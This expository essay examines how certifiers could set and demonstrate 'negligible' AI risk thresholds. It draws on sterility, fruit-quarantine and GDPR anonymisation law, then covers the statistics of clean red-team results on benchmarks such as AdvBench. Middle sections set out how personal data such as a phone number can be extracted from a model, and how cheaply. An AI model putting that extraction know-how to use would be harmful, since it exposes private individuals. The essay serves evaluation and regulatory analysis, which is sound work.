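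The FAA does not apply the probability requirement to some cabin safety equipment used in evacuations, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Attacks on an AI model vary at least as much as evacuations do, which suggests that certifiers should sometimes require specific safeguards instead of a probability that nobody can calculate.

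### One in a million per sterile item

Strictly speaking, a sterile product contains no living microbes. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, accepts that nobody can show this for a whole batch, so it defines sterility as a probability. For injections and similar products sterilised in their final form, the generally accepted limit is a one-in-a-million chance per item that a living microbe remains. The industry calls this probability the sterility assurance level.

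Testing an item destroys it, so manufacturers test very few, often 20 from a batch. If a proportion p of the batch is contaminated, the chance that all 20 are clean is about (1 − p)²⁰.

| Proportion of batch contaminated | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1 in a million | 99.998% |

The FDA uses the example of a batch with 0.1% contamination to warn drug makers how little the test can detect. Even a batch with 1% contamination, 10,000 times the limit, passes about four times in five. USP's *Sterility Tests* therefore treats a pass as showing only that no microbe was found in the sample under the conditions of the test. A clean red-team result should likewise be reported as showing only that the attacks tried did not succeed under the conditions of the test.

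The real evidence comes from the sterilisation process. Engineers measure how quickly heat kills a resistant microbe and express the result as a D value, the time needed to kill 90% of the population. If N₀ microbes are present at the start, the expected number still alive after t minutes is

N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

USP gives the example of bacterial spores with a D value of 1.5 minutes. If an item starts with a million of them, one survivor is expected after nine minutes. After 18 minutes the expected number is one in a million, which is also very nearly the chance that at least one spore is alive. Nobody observes the second half of this decline. Engineers extrapolate it from the kill rate they measure while there are still survivors to count.

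For products that tolerate heat, manufacturers add a large margin known as overkill. They design the process for about a million highly resistant microbes on each item, far more than it is likely to carry. If prolonged heat would damage the product, they instead have to study the microbes present on many batches before sterilisation.

Radiation sterilisation also relies on extrapolation. In *Determination of the Sterilization Dose of Gamma-Ray Irradiation*, researchers irradiated 100 samples of a membrane for gum surgery at a "verification dose", lower than the full dose, and microbes grew on one of them. The international standard allowed growth on up to two, so the researchers accepted the result and used the standard to set the full dose, which is meant to leave a one-in-a-million chance of a live microbe on a membrane. Testing 100 membranes was enough because the standard relies on extensive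 knowledge of how radiation kills microbes.

The extrapolation is reliable only if the factory using it is well run. *Microbial Landscape of Pharmaceutical Failures*, a review of 21 years of FDA enforcement reports, links recalls over sterility to poor staff practices, loss of control over the production process and badly designed operations, none of which the kill curve covers.

Some drugs can't be sterilised in their final containers, so manufacturers sterilise the parts separately and assemble them in a clean room. *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors* points out that the international definition of the sterility assurance level covers only the state of an item after sterilisation. The definition doesn't fit clean-room assembly, which has no final killing step to measure, so USP relies on risk assessments instead. Safety training for AI models looks more like clean-room assembly than sterilisation,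 since nobody has measured a constant rate at which it removes dangerous answers.

### Thirty-two survivors in a million

Plant-quarantine officials can test their threshold directly. Exported fruit may carry insects that would become pests in another country, so exporters treat it with heat, cold, gas or radiation. American regulators often require a treatment to kill or sterilise 99.9968% of the insects, or all but about 32 in a million. This standard is called "probit 9", after the statistical method used to relate dose to deaths.

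*Current Trends in Quarantine Entomology* (Follett and Neven, 2006) explains that showing with 95% confidence that a treatment lets no more than 32 in a million insects survive requires treating at least 93,613 insects without a survivor. If the true survival rate were 32 in a million, a test of that size would produce no survivors only about 5% of the time. Japan, Australia and New Zealand accept 99.99% mortality, which takes about 30,000 insects to show. Sterility engineers can't use this method because directly demonstrating a rate of one non-sterile item in a million would use up about three million items.

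Some insects would have died without treatment, so their deaths should not count as evidence that it works. Researchers estimate how many by keeping an untreated group. According to Follett and Neven, if only 60% of a 5,000-insect control group survives, the test needs about 50,000 treated insects instead of 30,000. Red teams have a similar problem with prompts so badly written that they would not elicit the behaviour even from a model with no safeguards. Adding thousands of these prompts to a test makes a clean result look stronger without providing more evidence.

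Griffin (2013), in *Review of Phytosanitary Security Based on a Probit9 Treatment Standard*, traces the number to a 1939 circular by Baker, a US Department of Agriculture scientist who proposed it for fruit flies. It was then ignored in the literature until 1963. Griffin, who worked for the same department, concludes that no specific scientific data support using the number as a general standard.

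Griffin mainly objects that officials should care about the number of survivors rather than the percentage killed, and that number depends on how many insects were in the fruit to begin with. Inspectors found three live codling moth larvae in 326,625 packed nectarines from California. At that rate, an average shipment of 89,600 fruits would contain fewer than one larva before treatment. Follett and Neven report that killing 77.74% would be enough to prevent a mating pair in a single shipment with 95% confidence. The probit 9 treatment reduces the chance of a surviving pair to 1.7 in ten billion, and unnecessarily harsh treatments can damage fruit. But in a cargo with a million insects, about 32 would survive the same treatment.

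### Does it matter that the numbers began as guesses?

An arbitrary number can still be useful if everyone applies it, because it makes decisions more predictable than the courts' flexible standards do. HSE says its guidance to inspectors aims to make decisions consistent and transparent. New Jersey's rules for waste incinerators, which Kelly quotes, treated added lifetime risks below one in a million as negligible and risks above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and officials used their judgement only for risks in between.

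This defence works only if the convention makes decisions consistent, and the arsenic rules show that officials can cite the same well-known number while applying different standards. A convention also deserves more trust if experience can correct it. Crashes are hard to miss, and the FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under its rules have had an acceptable safety record. But that record supports the whole system of design rules and judgement, not the one-in-a-billion figure alone. The lifetime cancer threshold has no comparable check, because about one American in three develops cancer anyway and nobody could notice an extra case per million.

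An AI threshold could have either problem. Users may report insults or leaked addresses, and a developer can adjust the threshold in response. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the developer may learn of it only after an outbreak, or never.

### Borrowing a number for AI

A certifier who borrows one of these figures has to keep its unit, because a small risk per answer can add up to a large risk over a lifetime. If someone receives 20 chatbot answers a day for 70 years, and each answer carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, their lifetime risk is about 40%, while the cancer threshold is a lifetime risk of one in a million. The figure also has to match the people at risk. A user who asks for a pathogen protocol may be the only person who sees the answer, but the victims are strangers, so HSE's criterion for accidents with many deaths is a better starting point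 than its figure for individuals.

The exposure has to be known as well. Airlines count flight hours, and inspectors can sample nectarines. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can at least estimate how many requests concern explosives or viruses. Once the weights are public, nobody can count the requests, so the developer has no reliable exposure figure to multiply by.

Justifying a very small number also requires a physical or design model to estimate what people can't measure from what they can. Sterility engineers use the kill curve, and aircraft designers combine the failure rates of separate parts. An AI developer might try the aircraft method on layers of safeguards, but a disguised request may get past more than one layer for the same reason. If trained refusal fails on one dangerous request in 1,000 and a filter misses one in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives one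 in a million. If the filter missed half of the requests that defeated refusal, however, the combined rate would be one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher. The developer would therefore need to test the filter on requests that have already defeated refusal.

Without such a model, a certifier, like the quarantine researchers, can claim only what the number of trials supports. If the certifier draws roughly 94,000 prompts at random from a defined set, collects one response to each and never sees the behaviour, the supported claim is that the behaviour occurs in at most about 32 in a million responses to prompts drawn the same way.

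## When is the chance of extracting personal data from a model "insignificant"?

European data-protection authorities already have to judge whether someone can get hidden information out of a model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. A developer that trains a model on personal data therefore has good reason to argue that the finished model is anonymous.

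In September 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) when this argument should succeed. The Board's main job is to ensure that authorities across Europe apply the GDPR consistently. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous and told authorities to decide case by case.

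### Two likelihoods, for every person

The EDPB accepts that training data can stay "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to give it out. It first tells authorities to look for evidence that personal data "cannot be extracted" by reasonable means. Five paragraphs later it requires only that two likelihoods be "insignificant":

- Direct extraction: someone works personal data out of the model itself, with little or no use of the query interface.
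- Queries: someone obtains personal data from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident.

A filter on the model's answers may reduce the second likelihood without affecting the first. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter, so a developer that publishes the weights cannot rely on the filter.

Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a developer can't average them across people. Suppose a model is trained on data about a million people and outputs the phone numbers of ten of them whenever someone asks. The average probability is one in 100,000, but the model fails the test because the probability for those ten people is 100%.

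A tester who checked 1,000 of the million people at random would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten, so it makes more sense to look for the people most at risk. Models tend to memorise rare and duplicated records first, according to *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance from CNIL, the French data-protection authority.

The EDPB lists several attacks that developers might test a model against. They include making the model repeat its training text, reconstructing training records, and membership inference, which is working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The amount of testing an authority expects can depend on who has access. Employees using an internal model are a known group, while an unknown number of people might attack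 a public model with unknown methods. The developer of an internal model still has to consider outsiders who might get hold of it.

The burden of proof is on the developer, as it was on the makers of plastic bottles in American food law. If the authority cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the protective measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB would like those documents to include measurements of the likelihood of re-identification, but it does not say how low that likelihood must be.

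### Where the word comes from

The term "insignificant" comes from a Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) case, *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Breyer had visited several German federal websites and sued to stop the government storing his IP address. The address changed with each connection, and only his internet provider could link it to his name. The court asked whether the government had a means of identifying him that it was reasonably likely to use.

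The Court held that the website operator would have no such means if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took so much time, cost and manpower that the risk "appears in reality to be insignificant". German law did not let the internet provider give the name directly to the operator. But after a cyberattack, for example, the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could obtain the name. The address was therefore personal data, subject to checks by the German court.

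The CJEU considered the obstacles to website operators obtaining a name, and found that a lawful way to get it was enough to make the risk more than insignificant. It did not estimate how often operators obtained names this way. An AI developer who reports only that extraction has been rare so far would therefore not be addressing the court's test.

A later case concerned how much skill to assume in a person trying to identify someone. The EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release about a researcher without naming her, and a German journalist worked out who she was. According to the European Law Blog (2024), a lower EU court found that the press release contained no personal data, because an investigative journalist with special knowledge was not an "average reader". The CJEU overturned that decision on 7 March 2024. The case went back to the lower court, which ordered the European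 Commission to pay the researcher €50,000 in *OC v European Commission* (2025).

The EDPB has since explained that a press release is meant for journalists, including investigative ones, so their research skills count. Similarly, showing that ordinary users fail to extract personal data from a public chatbot would not be enough if skilled attackers are also likely to try.

Other privacy rules use equally vague words. The UK regulator asks whether the chance of identification is "sufficiently remote". US health-privacy rules allow an expert to determine that the risk of identifying a patient is "very small", if the expert documents the methods and results. In all three systems, whoever applies the test has to decide what number, if any, the words stand for.

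### Whose abilities count, and for how long

The CJEU clarified in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes, which it could still link to the names, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The CJEU held that the comments might still not be personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte could not undo the coding or identify the commenters in some other way.

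By the same reasoning, a model could be anonymous for a customer who can only send it queries but not for the developer, who has the weights and perhaps the training data. This makes the test easier to meet when access to the model is restricted, but helps much less when the developer publishes the weights. The Court added that data count as personal when an organisation passes them on and "it cannot be ruled out" that the recipients have reasonable means of identifying people.

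In July 2026 the Board included this ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), open for comment until 30 October 2026 according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace the 2014 guidance that the Board, in its opinion on AI models, had told authorities to use. The draft repeats that the likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it limits several arguments for calling a likelihood insignificant.

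The EDPB warns against relying on the argument that nobody would want the data, because a lack of motive is hard to prove, can change, and does not prevent accidents. The value of the data still matters if it would make an attack worthwhile.

Another reason to call the risk insignificant is that extraction would be illegal. *Breyer* accepted this reason, and the draft keeps the general assumption that people obey the law. But evidence of a concrete risk can rebut that assumption, for example if the authorities rarely enforce the prohibition or people have broken it in similar situations. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, so a chatbot's terms of service cannot make extraction unlikely by themselves, although they can supplement technical protections.

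Many re-identification techniques already run on ordinary computers, and in the draft the EDPB also says it thinks AI agents will probably make them cheaper still. It recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. Anonymous data become personal again if the likelihood stops being insignificant. A certificate based on the attacker's costs therefore needs an expiry date or a schedule for rechecking it.

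The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB*, by digidata, welcomes the draft's attention to context but considers its procedure too burdensome at a time when the EU is trying to simplify its digital laws through a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. That seems a fair criticism of the full procedure, which can require a separate assessment for each organisation that might see the data. The draft also offers a simpler version that ignores differences between organisations, but this version sometimes treats anonymous data as personal.

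### Putting a number on extraction

Suppose a model's training data included the phone number of someone called Anna, and a certain prompt makes the model produce it with probability q per response. By the exposure formula, an attacker who samples n responses gets the number at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 10,000, this probability is 9.5% after 1,000 responses and 63% after 10,000. The attacker needs about 0.693 ÷ q responses for an even chance, or about 6,900 in this example.

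The legal test concerns effort, so it helps to convert the number of responses into a cost. The prices in this table are assumptions chosen to make the sums easy.

| Probability per response (q) | Responses for an even chance | Cost at €0.001 per response | Cost at €0.0001 per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | €7 | €0.70 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | €693 | €69 |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million | €693,000 | €69,300 |
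| 1 in a trillion | 693 billion | €693 million | €69 million |

Spending €7 is not a disproportionate effort. At one in a million, the threshold many safety regulators use, the cost is €693, which someone trying to find a former partner might well pay. For private contact details, a per-response probability of one in a million therefore looks too high to be insignificant unless the operator can also limit the number of queries. The last column shows the effect of a 90% fall in prices if the model stays the same.

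A developer can measure q without sampling, because it has the weights and knows the number it is looking for. It feeds the prompt and Anna's number into the model and multiplies the probabilities the model gives the number's tokens. If the number has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 40%, the whole number has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. A test that checked only the model's most likely answer could easily miss the number, since another token may be more likely at every step.

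This calculation gives the probability for one prompt and one way of writing the number. Another prompt might make the model far more likely to output the number, and the model might write it with spaces or a country code. The developer has to add up the probabilities of the different formats and try prompts that an attacker could plausibly write. A prompt containing the rest of Anna's customer record would be a fair test only if attackers could obtain that record.

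The attacker also has to recognise the right answer. If the model gives a different plausible number each time, 6,900 responses may produce thousands of candidates with nothing to show which is Anna's. The EDPB, for example, does not count it as identification when someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees but gets only one right and cannot tell which. A tester who counts every appearance of the correct number may therefore overstate the risk. However, the attacker could still pick out Anna's number if it appeared more often than any wrong one, or if they could ring the numbers to check.

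### Probability against effort

The table assumes one attack and one target chance of success. Holzenberger and Maxwell, in *A Quantitative Approach to the GDPR's Anonymization and Pseudonymization Tests* (2025), propose charting the probability of re-identification against the attacker's effort. They use methods from law and economics to express the GDPR's vague standards mathematically, and apply the anonymisation test to a large language model, among other cases.

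The formula above gives a simple curve of this kind. If q is one in a million and each response costs €0.001, an attacker who spends €1 has a 0.1% chance of success. Spending €100 raises it to 9.5%, and spending €10,000 makes success almost certain. Another attack, such as training the model further on similar records, would have a different curve, and might cost more at the start but then succeed much more often. For each level of effort, the certifier needs the probability that the best attack available at that price will succeed.

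The graph makes clear that "insignificant" hides two choices: how much effort is reasonable, and what chance of success is acceptable at that effort. A developer and a regulator who disagree can at least find out which of the two they disagree about. Holzenberger and Maxwell present their graphs as an aid to such discussions and a supplement to qualitative methods. The curve is only as good as the attacks behind it, however, and a cheaper attack discovered next year would move it. (Effort can also serve as a measure for safeguards against misuse.)

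### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. Developers usually achieve it by limiting the influence of each training example and adding random noise during training. Let D be a training set that includes Anna's record, and let D′ be the same set without it. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets and every set S of possible results,

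Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including Anna's record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would be without her record, plus a small amount δ. This limit covers whatever an attacker later does with the model, including methods nobody has invented yet, which is a great advantage over attack tests.

The comparison also fits the EDPB's view of when a model reveals someone's data. Its draft guidelines suggest producing two versions of the data to be assessed, one from the original records and one from the same records without the individual's record. If an inference about that person works equally well on both versions, it comes from knowledge about people in general, not from that person's record.

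How much the guarantee is worth depends on ε. Suppose an attacker who tries to work out Anna's phone number from a model trained without her record has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it right. With δ set to zero, the attacker's chance against a model trained with her record is at most:

| ε | Multiplier (e^ε) | Highest possible chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a billion |
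| 10 | 22,000 | 22 in a million |
| 20 | 485 million | 49% |

These are upper limits, and the true chance may be far lower. But a developer who says a model is differentially private without giving ε has not ruled out a 50% chance of extraction.

The extra term δ can matter more than ε. If δ is one in a million, the limit in the first row rises from 2.7 in a billion to about one in a million. The limit also depends on what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single documents with ε at 1, and Anna's number appears in 20 of them, ε for all 20 together is 20, which brings the limit back to 49%. Removing duplicates before training therefore strengthens the protection in practice.

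The mathematics of differential privacy does not determine which values of ε and δ are good enough. The CNIL recommends training methods with "acceptable levels" of differential privacy and gives no figure. The EDPB lists the technique among the measures that authorities should consider but treats none of them as conclusive.

### How the French regulator tests the claim

The CNIL finalised its method in July 2025. A developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorised personal data, such as names or exact birth dates in the training set, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, or a function that includes generating text similar to the training data. Sometimes one sign is enough to require attack tests. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model learns to recognise domestic appliances from electricity use. If only a few households in the training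 data own a certain appliance, the model may be noticeably more confident about those households, which would reveal that they were in the data.

A model may have memorised data even if none of these signs is found. The CNIL gives the same warning about quick tests with a few well-chosen prompts, which can reveal memorisation but cannot rule it out.

Testing should start with the easiest attacks and move to harder ones. Once an attack succeeds, the developer can stop, but must then assume that the attack is equally likely to extract every type of personal data in the training set. In the CNIL's example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then on medical reports from which it has removed direct identifiers. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can either treat the medical reports as equally exposed or run harder tests that might show they are safer.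 This is a sensible way to handle missing evidence, because a developer who tests less has to accept a more pessimistic conclusion.

If a model is not anonymous, the developer can put it inside a system that limits access and filters its answers. Use of that system may then fall outside the GDPR, provided the remaining likelihood of extraction is insignificant and users have no reasonably likely means of accessing the underlying model. The developer must run attack tests in this case, whereas a developer claiming that a model is anonymous needs them only "in most cases". The stricter rule is reasonable because the model is acknowledged to contain personal data and only the safeguards prevent their extraction.

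Few developers have the tools for such tests. Existing attack software mostly comes from academic experiments and takes a lot of work to adapt, and there is no common standard for coding the tests. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) describes an 18-month project that the CNIL launched with France's cybersecurity agency and other public bodies to build a shared software library for these tests. In early 2026 the partners looked for companies, laboratories and public bodies to try the library as unpaid volunteers. The call for volunteers, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), scheduled the library's publication for autumn 2026. Common software would make results from different developers easier to compare, but regulators would still have to decide which results are good enough.

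In case an assessment turns out to be wrong, the CNIL also recommends that developers recheck their analysis regularly and give users a way to report leaks. If someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer has to consider whether this is a data breach and, if it is likely to put people at risk, notify the CNIL within 72 hours. The developer may escape liability if its analysis was thorough and well documented, the attack depended on an unforeseeable advance, and the developer responded properly. The CNIL may still order it to retrain or withdraw the model, depending on how serious the incident is.

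## How much does a test with no failures prove?

A test has a clean result when nobody observes the behaviour. This result is consistent with a true probability of zero, but also with many probabilities above zero. The upper confidence bound is the largest probability consistent with the result at a stated level of confidence.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model shows a behaviour with probability p per response, and a tester collects n independent responses. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

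(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 responses with no failures, a tester can rule out a failure probability above 2.95% per response with 95% confidence, because any higher probability would give a clean result less than 5% of the time.

Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends it for samples of more than 30, though it is close even with 20 patients, giving 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

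Eypasch was writing for surgeons who reported keyhole operations without any disasters. None of the published series he checked included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or death. Depending on the size of the series, the reports were still compatible with a risk of between 4 in 1,000 and 12 in 100. Drug-safety staff use the same rule when a particular side effect never appeared in a trial, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it. A side effect that nobody has seen may then get a higher official frequency than it really has, which can look paradoxical.

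The exact formula also gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a given rate:

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than ruling out a much lower failure rate. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more trials, while ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

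Some testers use a two-sided interval, which keeps half of the 5% for a lower limit. With no failures, the lower limit is zero anyway, and the upper limit becomes 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Nazeri and colleagues used this version, so 12 answers with no failures from Phi-4 gave them an upper limit of 26.4%, compared with 22% under the one-sided formula.

With exactly one failure in n trials, the one-sided bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a tester could still rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with roughly 4,700 trials. But the test plan has to allow for the extra trials from the start. A tester who intends to stop at 2,995 trials and continues only because of a failure is giving the model a second chance to pass, which raises the real error rate above 5%.

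### What statisticians and cryptographers mean by negligible

The 5% in these formulas is the error rate of a procedure, not a level at which a behaviour becomes negligible. Suppose a certifier passes any model that gives 2,995 clean responses. A model whose true failure rate is exactly one in 1,000 will pass about 5% of the time. If a developer submits 20 such models, or 20 slightly different versions of one model, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. So the certifier needs to know about every test the developer ran, including those its models failed.

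Statisticians have a separate method for showing that something is too small to matter. Lakens (2017) complains in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often conclude an effect is absent because their test failed to find it. An equivalence test instead starts with a margin, the smallest effect anyone would care about, and checks whether the data rule out effects at least that large. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the whole population.

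The rule of three can be seen as an equivalence test for a probability, with the negligible-likelihood threshold as its margin. The test needs only an upper margin because a probability can't fall below zero.

Someone has to choose the margin, because statistical theory does not determine it. For lower back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line, researchers have used a margin of 9 millimetres because patients who improve by that much say they feel "slightly better". A generic drug counts as equivalent to the original if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them falls within the range 0.80 to 1.25. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, which gives the drug example, says there is no universal rule and that the choice depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result. An AI certifier therefore cannot justify a threshold by citing "standard statistical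 practice".

Cryptography has a formal definition of negligible, and it is tempting to borrow it. As Bellare (1997), in *A note on negligible functions*, explains, cryptographers express the idea that an attacker's chance of success is "too small to matter" by requiring it to be a negligible function of a security parameter. The parameter, n, is typically the length of a key. A function μ(n) is negligible if, for every polynomial p(n), there is some length beyond which

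μ(n) ≤ 1/p(n)

University of Toronto course notes, *Lecture 1*, give two examples. The function 1/n² is not negligible, because it is larger than 1/n³ for every n above 1. But 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, because as n grows it ends up below one divided by any polynomial. For a 128-bit key (n = 128), 1/n² is about one in 16,000 and 2⁻ⁿ is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

If an attacker's chance of success is negligible under this definition, it stays negligible when the attacker repeats the attack any polynomial number of times. Certifiers would love to have this property, since longer keys offset the added risk from repeated attempts. But the definition describes how fast a probability shrinks as keys get longer, not how large it is for a particular key. A function that equals 1 for every key up to 1,000 bits and 2⁻ⁿ for longer keys of n bits is negligible, even though every attack on a 1,000-bit key succeeds.

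A released language model has no setting like key length that its developer can keep raising to make attacks exponentially harder. When cryptographers need figures for a real system, they use concrete security, which puts an upper limit on the probability that an attacker with a fixed amount of computing time will succeed. That kind of limit is much closer to what an AI certificate needs.

### What 520 clean prompts show

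*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact bound to the collections of test prompts that AI researchers use most. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest collection Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and no harmful answers on it gives a bound of 0.14%, or about one in 700.

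A model that occasionally misbehaves can easily pass these tests. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, and a 12% chance of getting through 2,100. One that misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 has an 81% chance of passing the larger test. A developer who retested the one-in-1,000 model on 520 fresh prompts after every failed test would need fewer than two tests on average to get one with no failures.

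The same tests work quite well for common behaviours. A model that shows the behaviour on 1% of prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time. On these numbers, Kaur is right that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether have gone too far. Putting a limit on one model's rate also takes fewer prompts than showing that a new model is better than an old one. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 prompts with no failures, but detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

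Kaur's other measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the result. Suppose the model's rate is either some worrying value p or an acceptable value rp, where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. After n clean trials the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of the worrying hypothesis by Λ gives the new odds. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. If 520 prompts produce no failures, Λ is 0.77 for a failure rate of one in 1,000 against one in 2,000. Someone who gave the worse rate a 50% probability before the test should lower it only to about 44%. For 1% against 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, and the same person should lower it to about 7%.

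Kaur concludes from this that, for 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the rate is above 0.13%. This is correct but easy to misread, because above about 0.27%, as Kaur notes, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis. For example, the expected number of failures in 520 prompts is 5.2 at a rate of 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%. One failure is closer to 2.6, so it favours the 0.5% hypothesis, though less strongly than no failures would. Only between 0.13% and 0.27% does a clean result outweigh a failure that favours the riskier hypothesis.

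The comparison with half the rate matters a great deal here. Keeping 520 prompts and a worrying rate of one in 1,000, but changing the acceptable rate, gives:

| Acceptable rate | A clean result divides the odds of the worrying rate by | One failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1.7 | 595 |

The value of a clean result barely changes down the table, because the probability of a clean result under the acceptable hypothesis keeps rising but can't exceed 100%. The value of a failure, however, grows without limit. Kaur's finding that one failure is worth at most a factor of two follows from asking whether a rate has halved. A certifier usually wants to know whether a behaviour is negligible, and one confirmed failure can be enough to answer that question.

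The number of prompts a tester needs also depends on how close the acceptable failure rate is to the unacceptable one. Suppose the tester wants to cut the odds that a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, rather than at the acceptable rate, by a factor of ten. This takes about 2,300 prompts without a failure if the acceptable rate is close to zero, 4,600 if it is half the unacceptable rate, and 23,000 if it is 90% of it. Any report that quotes a likelihood ratio should therefore give both rates. How large a ratio to demand depends on how serious a mistake would be.

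Kaur also considers a tester who can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With r at 0.5, even finding no failures in all of them would not halve the odds of any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that level, Kaur wants developers to stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for other evidence. The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption, and it seems low if computing is the only cost. At the price of €0.001 per response used earlier for extraction attacks, three million responses would cost about €3,000, though it is harder to write three million prompts that really differ from one another.

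The prompts also have to come from the right population. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions that people had put to chatbots. On a measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real questions. A test with no failures limits the failure rate only on prompts like those tested, and applying that limit to real use requires a further assumption. Most real questions are harmless, though, so a benchmark could differ from them and still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

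### Similar prompts and imperfect graders

All these calculations assume independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Let m be the average number of prompts in a family, and let ρ be the correlation between results within a family, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Survey statisticians then reduce the sample size to

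n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274. The rule of three then gives a bound of 1.1%, nearly twice the original 0.57%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the 520 prompts count as about 153, and the bound rises to about 2%.

Kaur warns against reporting that figure as an exact bound, because the divisor describes how clustering affects the variability of an average, while the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which lets each family have its own failure rate and treats those rates as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For 52 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, this model gives a bound of 0.82%. The quick correction is about as far above that figure here as the uncorrected bound is below it, but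 it at least errs on the side of caution.

The correction also depends on what the certificate claims. Suppose a tester samples 100 responses to each of 100 prompts and finds no failures among the 10,000. If the claim covers only the average failure rate on those exact prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03%. If the claim covers other prompts of the same type, and each prompt either reliably causes a failure or reliably doesn't, the test has only 100 trials and the bound is 3%.

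Published reports don't always make clear which unit they counted. In Kaur's example, Anthropic tested Claude 2, a model from 2023, on 328 prompts and reported that four of them produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. Anywhere from 4 to 20 responses could have been bad, so the rate per response was somewhere between 0.24% and 1.2%, and the report does not allow readers to narrow it down. (When an attacker adapts to the model's answers, the whole campaign is the unit.)

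A clean result may also mean that the grader missed a failure. If the grader catches a share s of real failures (its sensitivity), each response produces a flagged failure with probability p × s. The usual bound therefore applies to p × s, and dividing it by s gives a bound on p. After 3,000 clean responses, the bound is 0.1% with a perfect grader, 0.125% with one that catches 80% of failures, and 1% with one that catches 10%. Applying both corrections to Kaur's 520 prompts, with families of ten and a grader that catches 80% of failures, raises the bound from 0.57% to about 1%.

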